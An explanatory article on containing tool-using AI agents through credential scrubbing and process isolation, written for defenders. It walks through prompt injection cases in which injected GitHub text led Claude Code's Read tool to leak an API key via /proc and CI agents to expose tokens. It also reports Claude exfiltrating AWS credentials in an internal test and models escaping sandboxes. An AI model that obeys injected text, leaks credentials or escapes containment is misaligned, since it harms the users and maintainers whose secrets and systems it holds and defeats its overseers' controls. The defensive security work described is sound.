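# Process isolation and credential scrubbing as containment for tool-using language models

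## What does a tool-using language model hold that must be contained?

Process isolation and credential scrubbing are two ways to limit what an attacker gains by steering a language model that can run commands. A language model on its own only reads and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a shell that runs commands, a file editor or a web browser. The agent then reads a lot of text that its operator did not write, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text. Training and filters make a model less likely to follow such instructions, but they do not guarantee that it will ignore them. Containment therefore assumes that the model will sometimes follow them and restricts what it can reach when it does.

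Credential scrubbing removes credentials (secrets that authorize actions, such as API keys, tokens and passwords) from the environment and files that the agent's commands can read. Process isolation runs those commands behind a boundary that something outside them enforces, anything from an operating-system sandbox to a separate machine. Both matter because the commands usually start with all the powers of whoever launched the agent, as a result of the path that a tool call takes.

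### The path of a tool call

The model itself executes nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a division of labour: the application declares which tools exist and what arguments they take, and the model chooses when to call one. The program on the application's side is the harness. It calls the model, passes the model's tool requests on and returns the results. One round goes like this:

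1. The harness sends the model the user's message, together with a list of tools and the form each tool's arguments must have.
2. The model replies with a structured request that contains the name of a tool and its arguments.
3. The harness reads the arguments and carries out the operation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back with the result added, and the model either requests another tool or finishes.

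Some tools run on the provider's servers. Anthropic runs web search and one kind of code execution this way, so those calls never touch the customer's machine. Shell commands and file edits usually run wherever the harness runs. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the developer's own computer. Its shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and starts a new local process (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user sees an answer.

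Step 3 uses ordinary operating-system mechanisms. On Linux, the harness duplicates itself with the system call fork, and the duplicate then loads the requested program with another, execve. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)*, the duplicate "inherits a copy of its parent's environment", which is a list of strings of the form name=value. It also inherits the parent's user and group IDs, according to *credentials(7)*, which uses "credentials" to mean identity numbers like these, not secrets. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks those IDs when a process tries to open a file, so a command that the model requested can read any file that the person who started the harness can read.

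A process started this way also inherits network access and can open connections to any address the machine can reach. According to OpenAI's documentation, the default sandbox in Codex keeps network access off until the user enables it. But Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared protocol, have to enforce their own limits.

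This is a risk because environments and home directories hold valuable secrets. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI Red Team, lists those that developers commonly keep on their machines: API keys in environment variables, cloud credentials and SSH keys in the home directory, and tokens in project settings files. Even sandboxed processes often inherit these secrets or can find them on disk, whether or not the task requires them. A child process inherits its parent's environment variables by default, but the parent can pass it a shorter list, and credential scrubbing depends on this.

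### Authority that nobody selects

Computer security calls this kind of inherited power ambient authority. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) defined it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compared it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

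A token in an environment variable is slightly different, because the remote service requires someone to present it. In practice the difference is small, because reading the variable takes no permission, and a client program that looks for its token in a known variable will present it without the caller choosing to.

The principle of least privilege is the usual standard for judging excess authority. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when a question about misuse comes up. They treated a violation as a warning that the design needs a closer look, not the principle as an absolute rule.

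Conventional operating systems make the principle of least privilege awkward to follow because they attach permissions to user accounts, and all of a user's programs share the account. Miller and colleagues argued that these systems lack an ability the principle requires, which is to start a single running copy of a program with only the part of the user's authority that it needs. An agent's shell command, for example, may need only one directory, but it runs with all of the account's permissions.

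Saltzer and Schroeder's companion principle, least common mechanism, is that designers should minimise the mechanisms that more than one user depends on, because anything shared is a potential path for information between users. This principle is relevant to machines that several jobs share.

### How outside text takes control

Broad authority is dangerous in an agent because strangers can influence what it does. Willison (2022) coined the term prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had just shown that GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the sentence it was translating contained an instruction to do so. Willison traced the weakness to developers joining their own instructions and somebody else's text into a single string. He compared it to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Sending the command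 and the data to the database separately reliably prevents SQL injection. Willison hoped for a similar remedy in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

In Goodside's example, the person typing was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker needs no contact with the model. In indirect prompt injection, as they called it, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository and waits for somebody else's model to retrieve them. In one test, web page text invisible to the human reader steered the Bing Chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. They concluded that letting a model process untrusted retrieved data is comparable to executing arbitrary code.

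That comparison fits the tool loop closely because, at step 4, the result of every tool call enters the same prompt as the user's request. A file, a web page or an error message therefore arrives through the same channel as instructions. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says the basic failure at the boundary between an agent and its tools is that the agent treats what a tool returned as a trusted instruction. According to NVIDIA, an attacker can leave such text for a coding agent in repositories, pull requests, version histories and the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session.

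### Exposure and misuse

An attacker whose text reaches an agent can do harm without getting it to reveal a password or any other secret. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a 1970s case involving a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

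According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the operators who had licensed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. The user never obtained write access to the directory but could use a program that had it. Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as a program that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately.

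Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a company that sells code-scanning tools, applies the idea to AI agents. The idea fits well, but an agent is a worse case than Hardy's compiler, which accepted a bad file name and otherwise did its normal job. An agent that follows injected text can take on a different job, using any tool the harness offers.

A credential is exposed when someone can read its value, and misused when someone wrongly uses the access it grants, whether or not they have ever read the value. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction between the unauthorised release of information and its unauthorised modification, and noted that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. An attacker who has read a token can use it from any machine until its owner revokes it. An attacker who can only steer the agent must act through the agent and loses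 that access when the agent stops, though stopping it does not undo what it has already published or deleted.

### The confinement problem

An exposed value is of little use to an attacker until it gets out. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to keep a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. In his setting, a customer uses a service that somebody else wrote, and the service may pass the customer's data to its owner. Lampson sorted the channels it could use into three classes. Storage channels are places that the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. His example was the bill, into which a service could encode a few bits. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a service could vary its load on the machine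 while another program measures the slowdown.

Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks. Lampson called this rule total isolation and rejected it as quite impractical, since it would rule out even routine requests to the operating system. He suggested limiting how much data covert channels can carry as a less demanding alternative to closing them. He also observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong output as evidence.

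With an agent, the commands that the model requests correspond to the service, and whoever wrote the injected text corresponds to its owner. An agent's legitimate channels are far wider than a bill, because it may post comments, push code and fetch web pages as part of its assigned work, and any of these actions can leak a secret. A residual channel is a path by which data or influence still crosses after a containment measure is in place.

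### What the two approaches change

Scrubbing reduces exposure, because a command cannot present a token to a service if the token is absent from every variable and file the command can read. But the command still runs on the same machine, normally as the same user, so it keeps its ambient authority over everything else. Scrubbing also cannot protect a credential that the command needs, because the command must be able to find the credential to use it.

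Isolation limits what a model's commands can reach. NVIDIA argues for enforcing it from the operating system because a harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot track the further processes the command launches, while a boundary beneath the application covers all of them. Isolation alone does not hide secrets, since a sandbox that inherits the full environment also inherits the credentials in it. The stronger arrangement keeps credentials outside the sandbox with a credential broker, a service that adds them to approved outgoing requests. The agent never sees the credentials, but it can still misuse them through requests the broker approves.

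### An agent that sorts issue reports

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an open-source project lets anyone with an account on its hosting site file an issue report. Each new report starts an automated job on a continuous integration (CI) runner. CI is the practice of building and testing code automatically whenever it changes, and a runner is the machine that runs a repository's automated jobs, often with credentials supplied to them. In this job, a harness gives the report to a language model, which can run shell commands to search the project's code and then labels the report, for example as "bug" or "documentation".

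The project's maintainers configured their credentials once for all jobs, so the sorting job has three in its environment: a key for the model provider's API, a repository token and a token for publishing the project's package. It also shares a build cache with the release job, which builds and publishes the package. A build cache stores files from one job so that later jobs don't have to produce them again.

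| What the job holds | What sorting needs | What the job holds beyond that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model API key | The harness uses it to call the model | The agent's shell commands can read it too |
| Repository token | Reading code and reports, adding labels | Permission to change the project's code |
| Package-publishing token | Nothing | Permission to release new versions to users |
| Shared build cache | Nothing | Permission to write files that the release job will load |
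| Network access | The model provider and the code-hosting site | Every other address on the internet |

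## How does credential scrubbing work, and where has it failed?

The issue-sorting job puts three credentials in the environment of an agent whose shell commands need at most one of them. The quickest remedy is to filter out the credentials those commands don't need before starting them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have such a filter built in, and it keeps a secret out of the environment of the commands it covers. The failures published in 2026 mostly involve tools the filter did not cover, secrets it did not recognise, and copies of secrets left on disk.

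### Building a smaller environment

A harness that scrubs repeats the same procedure each time it starts a command:

1. The harness holds the full environment of whoever launched it, including its own key for the model provider's API.
2. When the model requests a command, the harness copies the list of variables and drops entries from the copy. Alternatively, it starts with an empty list and copies selected entries in.
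3. It adds any variables the command should have. Claude Code, for instance, adds a session identifier that lets a script link back to the session that ran it.
4. It starts the command with the new list. On Linux, the call that loads a program takes the environment as an argument, so the command receives this list and no other.

Programs that the command launches inherit the same short list, so the harness doesn't have to track them to keep the secret out of their environments. This is useful because, as NVIDIA pointed out, a harness can't monitor what a command starts.

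The harness cannot scrub its own environment, because it needs its key for every request to the model. After step 4, the scrubbed command therefore runs alongside a process that still has all the credentials, usually under the same user account. On Linux, the kernel presents information about running processes as files in /proc, including the environment each process started with, and a process can normally read those files for other processes of the same user. A scrubbed command could in principle read the withheld credentials from its parent's entry.

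On Linux, Claude Code closes this path by running shell commands in a separate process namespace, according to *Environment variables*, Anthropic's reference page for the program's settings. A process namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own process list. The harness is not on the command's list, so the command cannot find the harness's entry in /proc. As a side effect, ordinary tools for listing and stopping processes no longer work on anything outside the namespace. Scrubbing therefore needs a small boundary between processes to be effective against a hostile command, even though it is supposed to work without one.

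Claude Code lets users define environment variables in a settings file, either in their home directory or in the project, and loads them into its own environment. Scrubbing can remove such a variable from a command's environment, but a command running as the same user can still read it from the settings file unless a sandbox or a permission rule prevents that.

### Names, values and allowlists

Step 2 is where designs differ, because a program has to decide which variables are secrets.

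Most filters select variables by name. Codex's filter removes any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in upper or lower case. This takes a few lines of code and catches most API keys, because developers tend to follow the naming convention. It misses any secret whose name contains none of these words. A common example is DATABASE_URL, which usually holds an address that includes the database's user name and password (a connection string). The filter also removes harmless variables whose names contain one of the words, such as Claude Code's MAX_THINKING_TOKENS setting, whose value is just a number.

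Name patterns are easy to get slightly wrong, too. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference*, which documents a small sandboxing tool, lists AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY as an example of what the pattern \*\_SECRET removes. Read literally, that pattern matches names that end in \_SECRET, but this one ends in \_KEY. Another of the tool's patterns may well catch it, but a user would have to test to know. Assay also removes variables that change which code a program loads when it starts, because an attacker who can set one can take over the program.

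Other filters examine the value. Many providers begin their keys with a fixed prefix, connection strings have a recognisable shape, and a long random mixture of letters and digits is probably a key. Claude Coder, a small agent project, uses all three signs, along with the variable's name, to redact secrets from its output. Its developers document as a weakness that it doesn't redact short and common values. Replacing every occurrence of a password like "secret" would corrupt unrelated text, so a value generally needs at least eight characters to qualify. A filter on environments avoids this corruption because it can drop the whole variable, but it still can't recognise a short, ordinary password by its value. It can also mistake a random-looking build identifier for a key.

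With an allowlist, the harness starts with an empty environment and copies in only the variables on a list, so it does not need to recognise secrets. Bernstein, a program that launches coding agents from several vendors, passes a basic set of variables plus a few for each agent: Claude Code gets the Anthropic key, Codex gets the OpenAI key and two related settings, and a generic agent gets no keys. A Stripe payment key or a database address on the same machine never reaches any of them unless the user adds it.

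Bernstein's allowlist surrounds the whole agent, however, so it has to let through the model key that the agent needs. The agent's own harness must then remove the key before running a command. A careful setup therefore has both an allowlist around the harness and a scrub between the harness and its commands.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, a principle they called fail-safe defaults. They reasoned that if a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas if a designer forgets an exclusion, the system allows something it shouldn't, which can go unnoticed for a long time. A name filter is a list of exclusions, so when a project adds a secret with an unusual name, the filter passes it to every command with no visible sign.

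Assay's developers rate the security of their default pattern filter as "medium" and recommend it for development and trusted code. They rate their strict mode as "high" and recommend it for CI jobs and untrusted code. These ratings are the developers' judgement rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind fail-safe defaults supports them.

### Six variables

Suppose an agent has to run a project's tests and then post the result on GitHub. It needs three environment variables: PATH, which tells the shell where to find programs; MAX_TOKENS, a number the test script reads; and GITHUB_TOKEN, which it needs for posting. The environment also contains three secrets the task does not need. One of them is PGPASSWORD, which the PostgreSQL database client reads and which holds a short everyday word.

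The table compares three filters. The name filter removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The value filter removes variables whose values contain known key prefixes, connection strings with passwords or long random strings. The allowlist keeps only the three variables the task needs.

| Variable | Secret? | Needed? | Name filter | Value filter | Allowlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
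| PATH | No | Yes | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| MAX_TOKENS | No | Yes | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Yes | Yes | Removes | Removes | Keeps |
| ANTHROPIC_API_KEY | Yes | No | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| DATABASE_URL | Yes | No | Keeps | Removes | Removes |
| PGPASSWORD | Yes | No | Keeps | Keeps | Removes |

The name filter misses two of the four secrets and removes two of the three variables that the task needs. The value filter misses one secret and removes one needed variable. The allowlist makes no errors, but only because somebody worked out beforehand what the task needs. A generic list of just PATH and a few similar basics would have let no secrets through, but it would have removed MAX_TOKENS and GITHUB_TOKEN.

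GITHUB_TOKEN is a problem for all three, because it is both secret and necessary, and no rule for sorting variables gets around that.

### Claude Code's subprocess scrub

Claude Code's scrub is off unless a user or workflow turns it on with the environment variable CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB. It covers shell commands, hooks (scripts that users configure to run at set points in a session) and MCP servers that run as local processes. It removes credentials for Anthropic and cloud providers, passwords embedded in the addresses of package registries, and anything else the program recognises as a credential. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, the program recognises credentials by the variable's name or value, so the scrub combines the first two methods in the table and does not use an allowlist.

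The scrub leaves two kinds of variable in place, proxy settings and GitHub tokens. Proxy settings are the addresses of intermediate servers that programs use to reach the internet. Without them, commands on many company networks could not connect to anything, though a proxy address can itself contain a user name and password. As in the worked example, GitHub tokens are probably kept because an agent in a repository's automated jobs often needs one to push code or post comments, and users would soon turn off a scrub that broke those tasks.

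The scrub is off by default on a developer's own machine. The GitHub Action for Claude Code runs the program on a CI runner in response to repository events. It enables the scrub automatically only when the maintainers have allowed people without write permission to trigger the job, as in the issue-sorting example.

In that example, the scrub would remove the model API key from the agent's shell commands, along with the package-publishing token if the scrub recognises it. The repository token would stay if it is a GitHub token, and it would keep its permission to change the project's code. The scrub would not affect the shared build cache or the open network. The maintainers would have to narrow the repository token's permissions themselves, for example by issuing a token that can only read code and add labels.

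To guard against misuse, Anthropic also lets an operator limit how many times per session the agent may run a particular script while the scrub is on, such as two runs of a deployment script. Anthropic describes this limit as defence in depth because it does not detect every way a command can run a script repeatedly.

### Codex's shell environment policy

Codex keeps its scrubbing rules in the shell_environment_policy section of its configuration file, and the harness applies them in a fixed order. The inherit setting determines whether the harness starts with the full environment ("all"), a minimal set of variables such as PATH and HOME ("core") or nothing ("none"). The harness then removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, unless the user has switched that filter off. Next, it removes any that match the user's own exclusion patterns. Finally, if there is an include_only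 list, it keeps only the remaining variables that are on the list. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives an example that keeps only PATH and HOME, which turns the policy into an allowlist.

The policy's defaults have changed. The commit (a recorded code change) that introduced it, *feat: introduce support for shell_environment_policy*, started from "core" with the name filter on. A later commit, *feat: change shell_environment_policy to default to inherit="all"*, started from the full environment and left the filter on. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide to the program, describes the later defaults in April 2026.

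With the six variables above, the original default would have let no secrets through. The later default lets through two, the database address and the database password. If the filter were also off, all four would pass. A single true-or-false setting controls the filter, and the evidence that it still defaults to filtering comes from a third party's guide and an old commit. A user who relies on the filter should therefore set ignore_default_excludes to false explicitly. OpenAI's sample configuration file lists the main settings and their defaults, and is the place to check what a given release does.

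OpenAI may have loosened a safe default because filtering can cause failures that are hard to diagnose. According to Vaughan's guide, when the filter removes a token that a program needs, the program often fails without revealing the cause. It carries on as an anonymous user, or stops with an error that doesn't mention the environment, so the developer has no reason to suspect the harness. Saltzer and Schroeder expected mistakes of this kind to be noticed quickly, but with environment variables they may not be.

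The name filter runs before the include_only list, so adding GITHUB_TOKEN to the list does not restore it. One solution is to turn the filter off and rely on the list alone. This is also safer, but a user who turns off the filter and forgets to set the list has no protection.

The cloud version of Codex avoids the sorting problem by removing all the secrets that the user has configured, whatever their names, before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, each task runs in two phases inside a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's machines. Only the setup phase, which comes before the agent phase, can use the secrets, for instance to download private packages. Commands that the model requests have no access to them, so the agent cannot do anything that requires one, such as running a test against a password-protected database.

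### A tool outside the scrub

On 5 June 2026, Microsoft published a case in which a scrub worked as designed but the key was still exposed. Its threat intelligence team tested the Claude Code GitHub Action with a workflow that people without write permission could trigger, so that the scrub would be on. The agent's shell commands ran inside Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, with credentials stripped from their environment, which Microsoft calls "a solid defense".

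The gap was in Claude Code's Read tool, which the model uses to read files. The harness scrubs the environment when it starts a new process, as it does for a shell command, but the Read tool ran as a function inside the harness itself. It was therefore outside the sandbox and had access to the harness's full environment. Injected text in GitHub content led the model to read the /proc file that lists the environment variables of whichever process reads it, in this case the harness. The file contained the Anthropic API key and could have contained any other credential that the workflow had supplied.

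Linux worked as designed here, because a process is allowed to read its own environment. The harness was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example. It used authority it held for its own purposes to open a file for the model.

Once the key was in the conversation, it could leak through any channel the workflow gave the agent, such as an issue comment, a web request or the job's log. Two further safeguards did not prevent this in Microsoft's test: the model's training, which makes it likely to refuse to reveal credentials it finds, and GitHub's secret scanner, which redacts strings that look like known kinds of credential.

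Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code version 2.1.128. The fix unconditionally blocks the Read tool from opening certain files under /proc. Microsoft demonstrated the exposure in a laboratory and does not report that anyone exploited it against a real project.

The fix stopped the Read tool from opening a few files but did not move it into the sandboxed process that runs shell commands. Microsoft notes that the key would have been absent from that process, so moving the tool would have dealt with the cause. Microsoft does not give Anthropic's reasons for leaving the tool in place, but some are easy to guess. Anthropic could not scrub the key from the harness, which needs it. Moving the tool would mean starting a separate process for file reads and giving it access to every file the tool legitimately opens, on every operating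 system Claude Code supports, and Bubblewrap exists only for Linux. Blocking a few files was a small change, and Anthropic shipped it within six days.

Like any list of exclusions, this protection covers only the files that somebody thought to name, and the Read tool still runs with the harness's authority. The list may be adequate, since Linux exposes a process's environment in a limited number of places. But each tool that a developer adds inside the harness may have the same weakness, and scrubbing credentials from child processes does not cover those tools.

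Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model examine the running system from the outside for an hour, which produced nothing usable. They found the gap after giving the model Claude Code's source code and directing its analysis themselves. It is mildly encouraging that the scrubbed and sandboxed shell held up during the outside examination, although an hour is a short test.

Microsoft assumes in its advice to maintainers that some credential will eventually leak. It recommends giving each workflow its own key with only the permissions it needs, and monitoring use at the provider for unfamiliar addresses or sudden increases. It also recommends the Agents Rule of Two, a design rule against letting one workflow combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to act externally.

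The same publication describes an attack that scrubbing would not have affected. It was one of the injection attempts in public repositories that Microsoft noticed before starting its investigation. The target was a bot that handled issues for a copy of a large documentation project and could search files, read them and propose changes. Text disguised as a feature request led the bot to add hostile code to a page and propose the change for merging. If a maintainer had accepted it, the code would have stolen session tokens from visitors to the site. The attack misused the bot's ordinary tools without exposing the bot's credentials.

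### Comment and Control

Seven weeks before Microsoft's publication, the security researcher Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins had shown that the problem affected more than one vendor. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), posted on 15 April, covers three agents that run on GitHub's CI runners: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read text from pull requests or issues, treat it as part of their task and run tools based on it. Outsiders could write that text and use it to make each agent reveal the repository's API keys or access tokens.

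The title is a pun on "command and control", the term for the server through which an attacker directs compromised machines. Here GitHub served that purpose, because the instructions arrived as GitHub content and the stolen values could come back the same way. The attacker needed no server of their own, so blocking the agent from contacting unfamiliar addresses would not have helped.

In Anthropic's review tool, according to SecurityWeek, the agent ran commands that extracted credentials, which then appeared in the job's log or in the tool's security findings. Scrubbing the commands' environment directly addresses this kind of exposure, as long as it covers those credentials. With Google's agent, the researchers got past the guardrails and obtained a complete API key.

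All three vendors paid the researchers a bounty, which suggests that they accepted the findings as genuine. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that administrators and scanning tools use to look up known vulnerabilities. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, a report for The Register, quotes Guan's objection that some users "are pinned to a vulnerable version". Pinning, which is normally good practice, means naming an exact version of an action in the workflow file so that it cannot change without the maintainers' knowledge. Because the harness does the scrubbing, a maintainer who has pinned an old version also keeps its old scrubbing, and will not learn that it needs replacing if nobody announces the flaw. The same is true for anyone still running Claude Code older than 2.1.128.

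### Shell snapshots

An environment variable normally disappears when the process that holds it ends. Codex, however, saves the state of the user's shell in files called shell snapshots. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that these files contain API keys in plain text, so the keys can outlast the process.

If that is right, the snapshot partly undoes the filtering. The environment policy controls what a command receives when it starts, but the snapshot is an ordinary file in the user's account that survives the session. A backup program may copy it, and other programs running as that user may be able to open it. Vaughan is an independent writer, so the claim needs confirmation from OpenAI or from a test on a named version. Anyone who runs Codex can look for the files.

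As a runtime defence, Vaughan proposes a stricter environment policy that starts from "core" and adds thirteen exclusion patterns. These cover the major cloud providers, anything with PASSWORD or CREDENTIAL in its name, and connection strings such as DATABASE_URL and REDIS_URL. The list is useful for showing what a filter for KEY, SECRET and TOKEN misses. In this configuration, however, the patterns remove almost nothing, because "core" has already reduced the environment to PATH, HOME and a few other basics before the harness applies them. They would matter for a user who starts from "all". Neither version of the policy deletes keys from existing files, so a user who finds a key in one has to delete the file and should replace the key.

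### What speaks for scrubbing

Scrubbing is easy to set up. It takes one variable in Claude Code and a few lines of configuration in Codex. It needs no virtual machine, proxy server or changes to the services that the credentials belong to. It works on both laptops and CI runners, and an operator can turn it on now and add a stronger boundary later.

Scrubbing also prevents the easiest kind of leak, in which a command prints credentials from its own environment. Developers and their scripts often print the environment when debugging, so this can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent investigating a failed build may print the variables, and the harness then sends the output to the model provider as part of the conversation and possibly writes it to a public log.

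The Microsoft case supports scrubbing as much as it counts against it. The researchers got the key from a tool that the scrub did not cover, not from the scrubbed environment, which is a reason to widen the coverage. For the issue-sorting job, the best version available for this amount of effort is an allowlist for the agent's commands, a repository token that can only read and label, and no package-publishing token. The last of these needs no filter, since the maintainers can stop supplying a token the job doesn't need.

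## What does running the agent's code in a separate process or machine prevent, and where has it failed?

After credentials are scrubbed, a command can still read the user's files and connect to any address. Process isolation limits both, and is meant to do so even when an attacker has persuaded the model to try to get around the limits.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards that look for instructions from strangers had nothing to detect, because the employee had entered the prompt. Blocking access to the credentials file or to the outside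 server would have stopped the leak, regardless of who wrote the instructions.

Isolation has still failed in several published cases. In most of them, the researchers got around the strongest part of the boundary by using something the builders had left outside it or connected through it, such as a tool, an approved website, a shared folder or a cloud identity.

### Four levels of isolation

Levels of isolation differ mainly in how much the agent's code shares with the host. A flaw in a shared part can let the code reach the host, so a boundary with fewer shared parts is generally stronger.

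An operating-system sandbox is the weakest level of isolation. The command runs as a process on the user's own machine, and the kernel blocks any file or network operation that the sandbox's rules forbid. macOS has a built-in sandboxing framework called Seatbelt, and Bubblewrap does a similar job on Linux. The command shares the kernel, disk and hardware with everything else on the machine, so its confinement depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaw and on the rules covering everything sensitive. But the sandbox adds very little delay, which suits an agent that runs hundreds of short commands.

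A container gives a group of processes their own file system, process list and network. The host's files are absent unless somebody mounts a host directory, which makes it visible inside the container. A program called the container runtime sets this up and the kernel enforces it, but the container and the host share that kernel. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a flaw in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes use, that let a container reach the host's files until the developers patched it. Some containers add a second layer of isolation. Anthropic's chat application, claude.ai, runs Claude's code in gVisor, which handles most of the code's operating system requests and passes few to the host's kernel.

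A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to keep the guest's memory and devices separate from the host's, so code that takes over the guest's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. MicroVMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker, are small virtual machines that leave out most of the simulated hardware so that they start quickly. The guest and the host share the physical hardware and the hypervisor, along with any folders and network connections that the builder passes through.

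The strongest level is a separate machine, which shares no hardware with the user's computer, so the agent's code can reach the user's systems only over the network. Most of these machines are containers or virtual machines in a provider's data centre, so the provider still relies on one of the weaker levels to isolate its customers from each other. The user's computer and the separate machine still share the network, any files the user copies over, and any identity the provider gives the machine.

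This order is based more on engineering judgement than on measurement. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments, including five on isolation and six on access control. None of these eleven papers compared its design with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark, so we can't yet tell from data which kind stops more attacks.

A misconfigured container may fail without any outside attacker, because models can find its weak points themselves. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, whose developers planted known kinds of weakness in containers and found that capable models could locate and exploit them. Models have also escaped containment outside benchmarks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face,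 a site that hosts AI models.

### What Claude Code's command sandbox covers

Even a strong isolation boundary does little to contain the parts of an agent that run outside it. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers shell commands, but most of the rest of the program runs outside it.

Anthropic added the sandbox because approval prompts were a poor safeguard. Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. With the sandbox on, Claude Code doesn't have to ask before running a command that stays inside it, which cut prompts by 84%.

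According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and does not run on native Windows. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can contact only approved hosts and can write only to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds. By default, they can still read almost the entire disk, including credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to withhold from these commands, so the user has to name the files to hide and the environment variables to remove.

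Reading is probably open by default because compilers, libraries and settings are scattered across a developer's disk, and a strict rule would break many builds. The network limit reduces the risk, since a command that reads an SSH key cannot send it to an arbitrary server. But whatever a command prints goes back to the harness and into the conversation, where the network limit on commands does not apply.

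Claude Code's file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. A sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands does not hide it from the Read tool, which Microsoft's researchers used to obtain an API key. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, the model may request a retry without the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the user or from a second model, or an existing rule allows it without a prompt. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because Bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has configured it to exit. An administrator can prevent both with two settings, and has good reason to when the agent runs unattended.

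Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. A hostile command can then no longer reach the user's laptop, but it may be able to reach the key used to call the model, because the harness that holds the key runs inside the same boundary.

### Managed Agents

Anthropic met this problem in Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers on Anthropic's infrastructure and entered public beta in April 2026. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first design put the harness, the sandbox where Claude's code ran, and the session (a log of everything that has happened in the task) in a single container. This was simple to build because file edits needed no network calls and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services.

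The single container caused reliability problems, apart from any security concerns. When it failed, the session was lost. An engineer investigating a stuck session had to open a shell inside a container that often held the customer's data. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The security problem was that the code Claude wrote ran in the same environment as the credentials. An attacker only had to inject text that got Claude to read that environment. With the tokens there, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and assign them work.

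Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, as the principle of least privilege suggests, but decided not to rely on them because a narrow scope "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". Such assumptions become less safe as models improve.

Narrow scopes are still useful, even though the argument is sound within its limits. A remote service will reject writes made with a read-only token, however capable the model is. A better model can, however, find more harmful uses for the operations the token permits. Narrow scopes also limit how an agent can misuse a token that is hidden from it, which hiding alone does not do.

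In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and treats it as one more tool:

1. The harness reads the session log and calls the model straight away, without a container.
2. If Claude asks to run code, the harness requests a container, and the service builds one from a standard recipe.
3. The harness sends the container the name of an operation and its input, and receives text in return.
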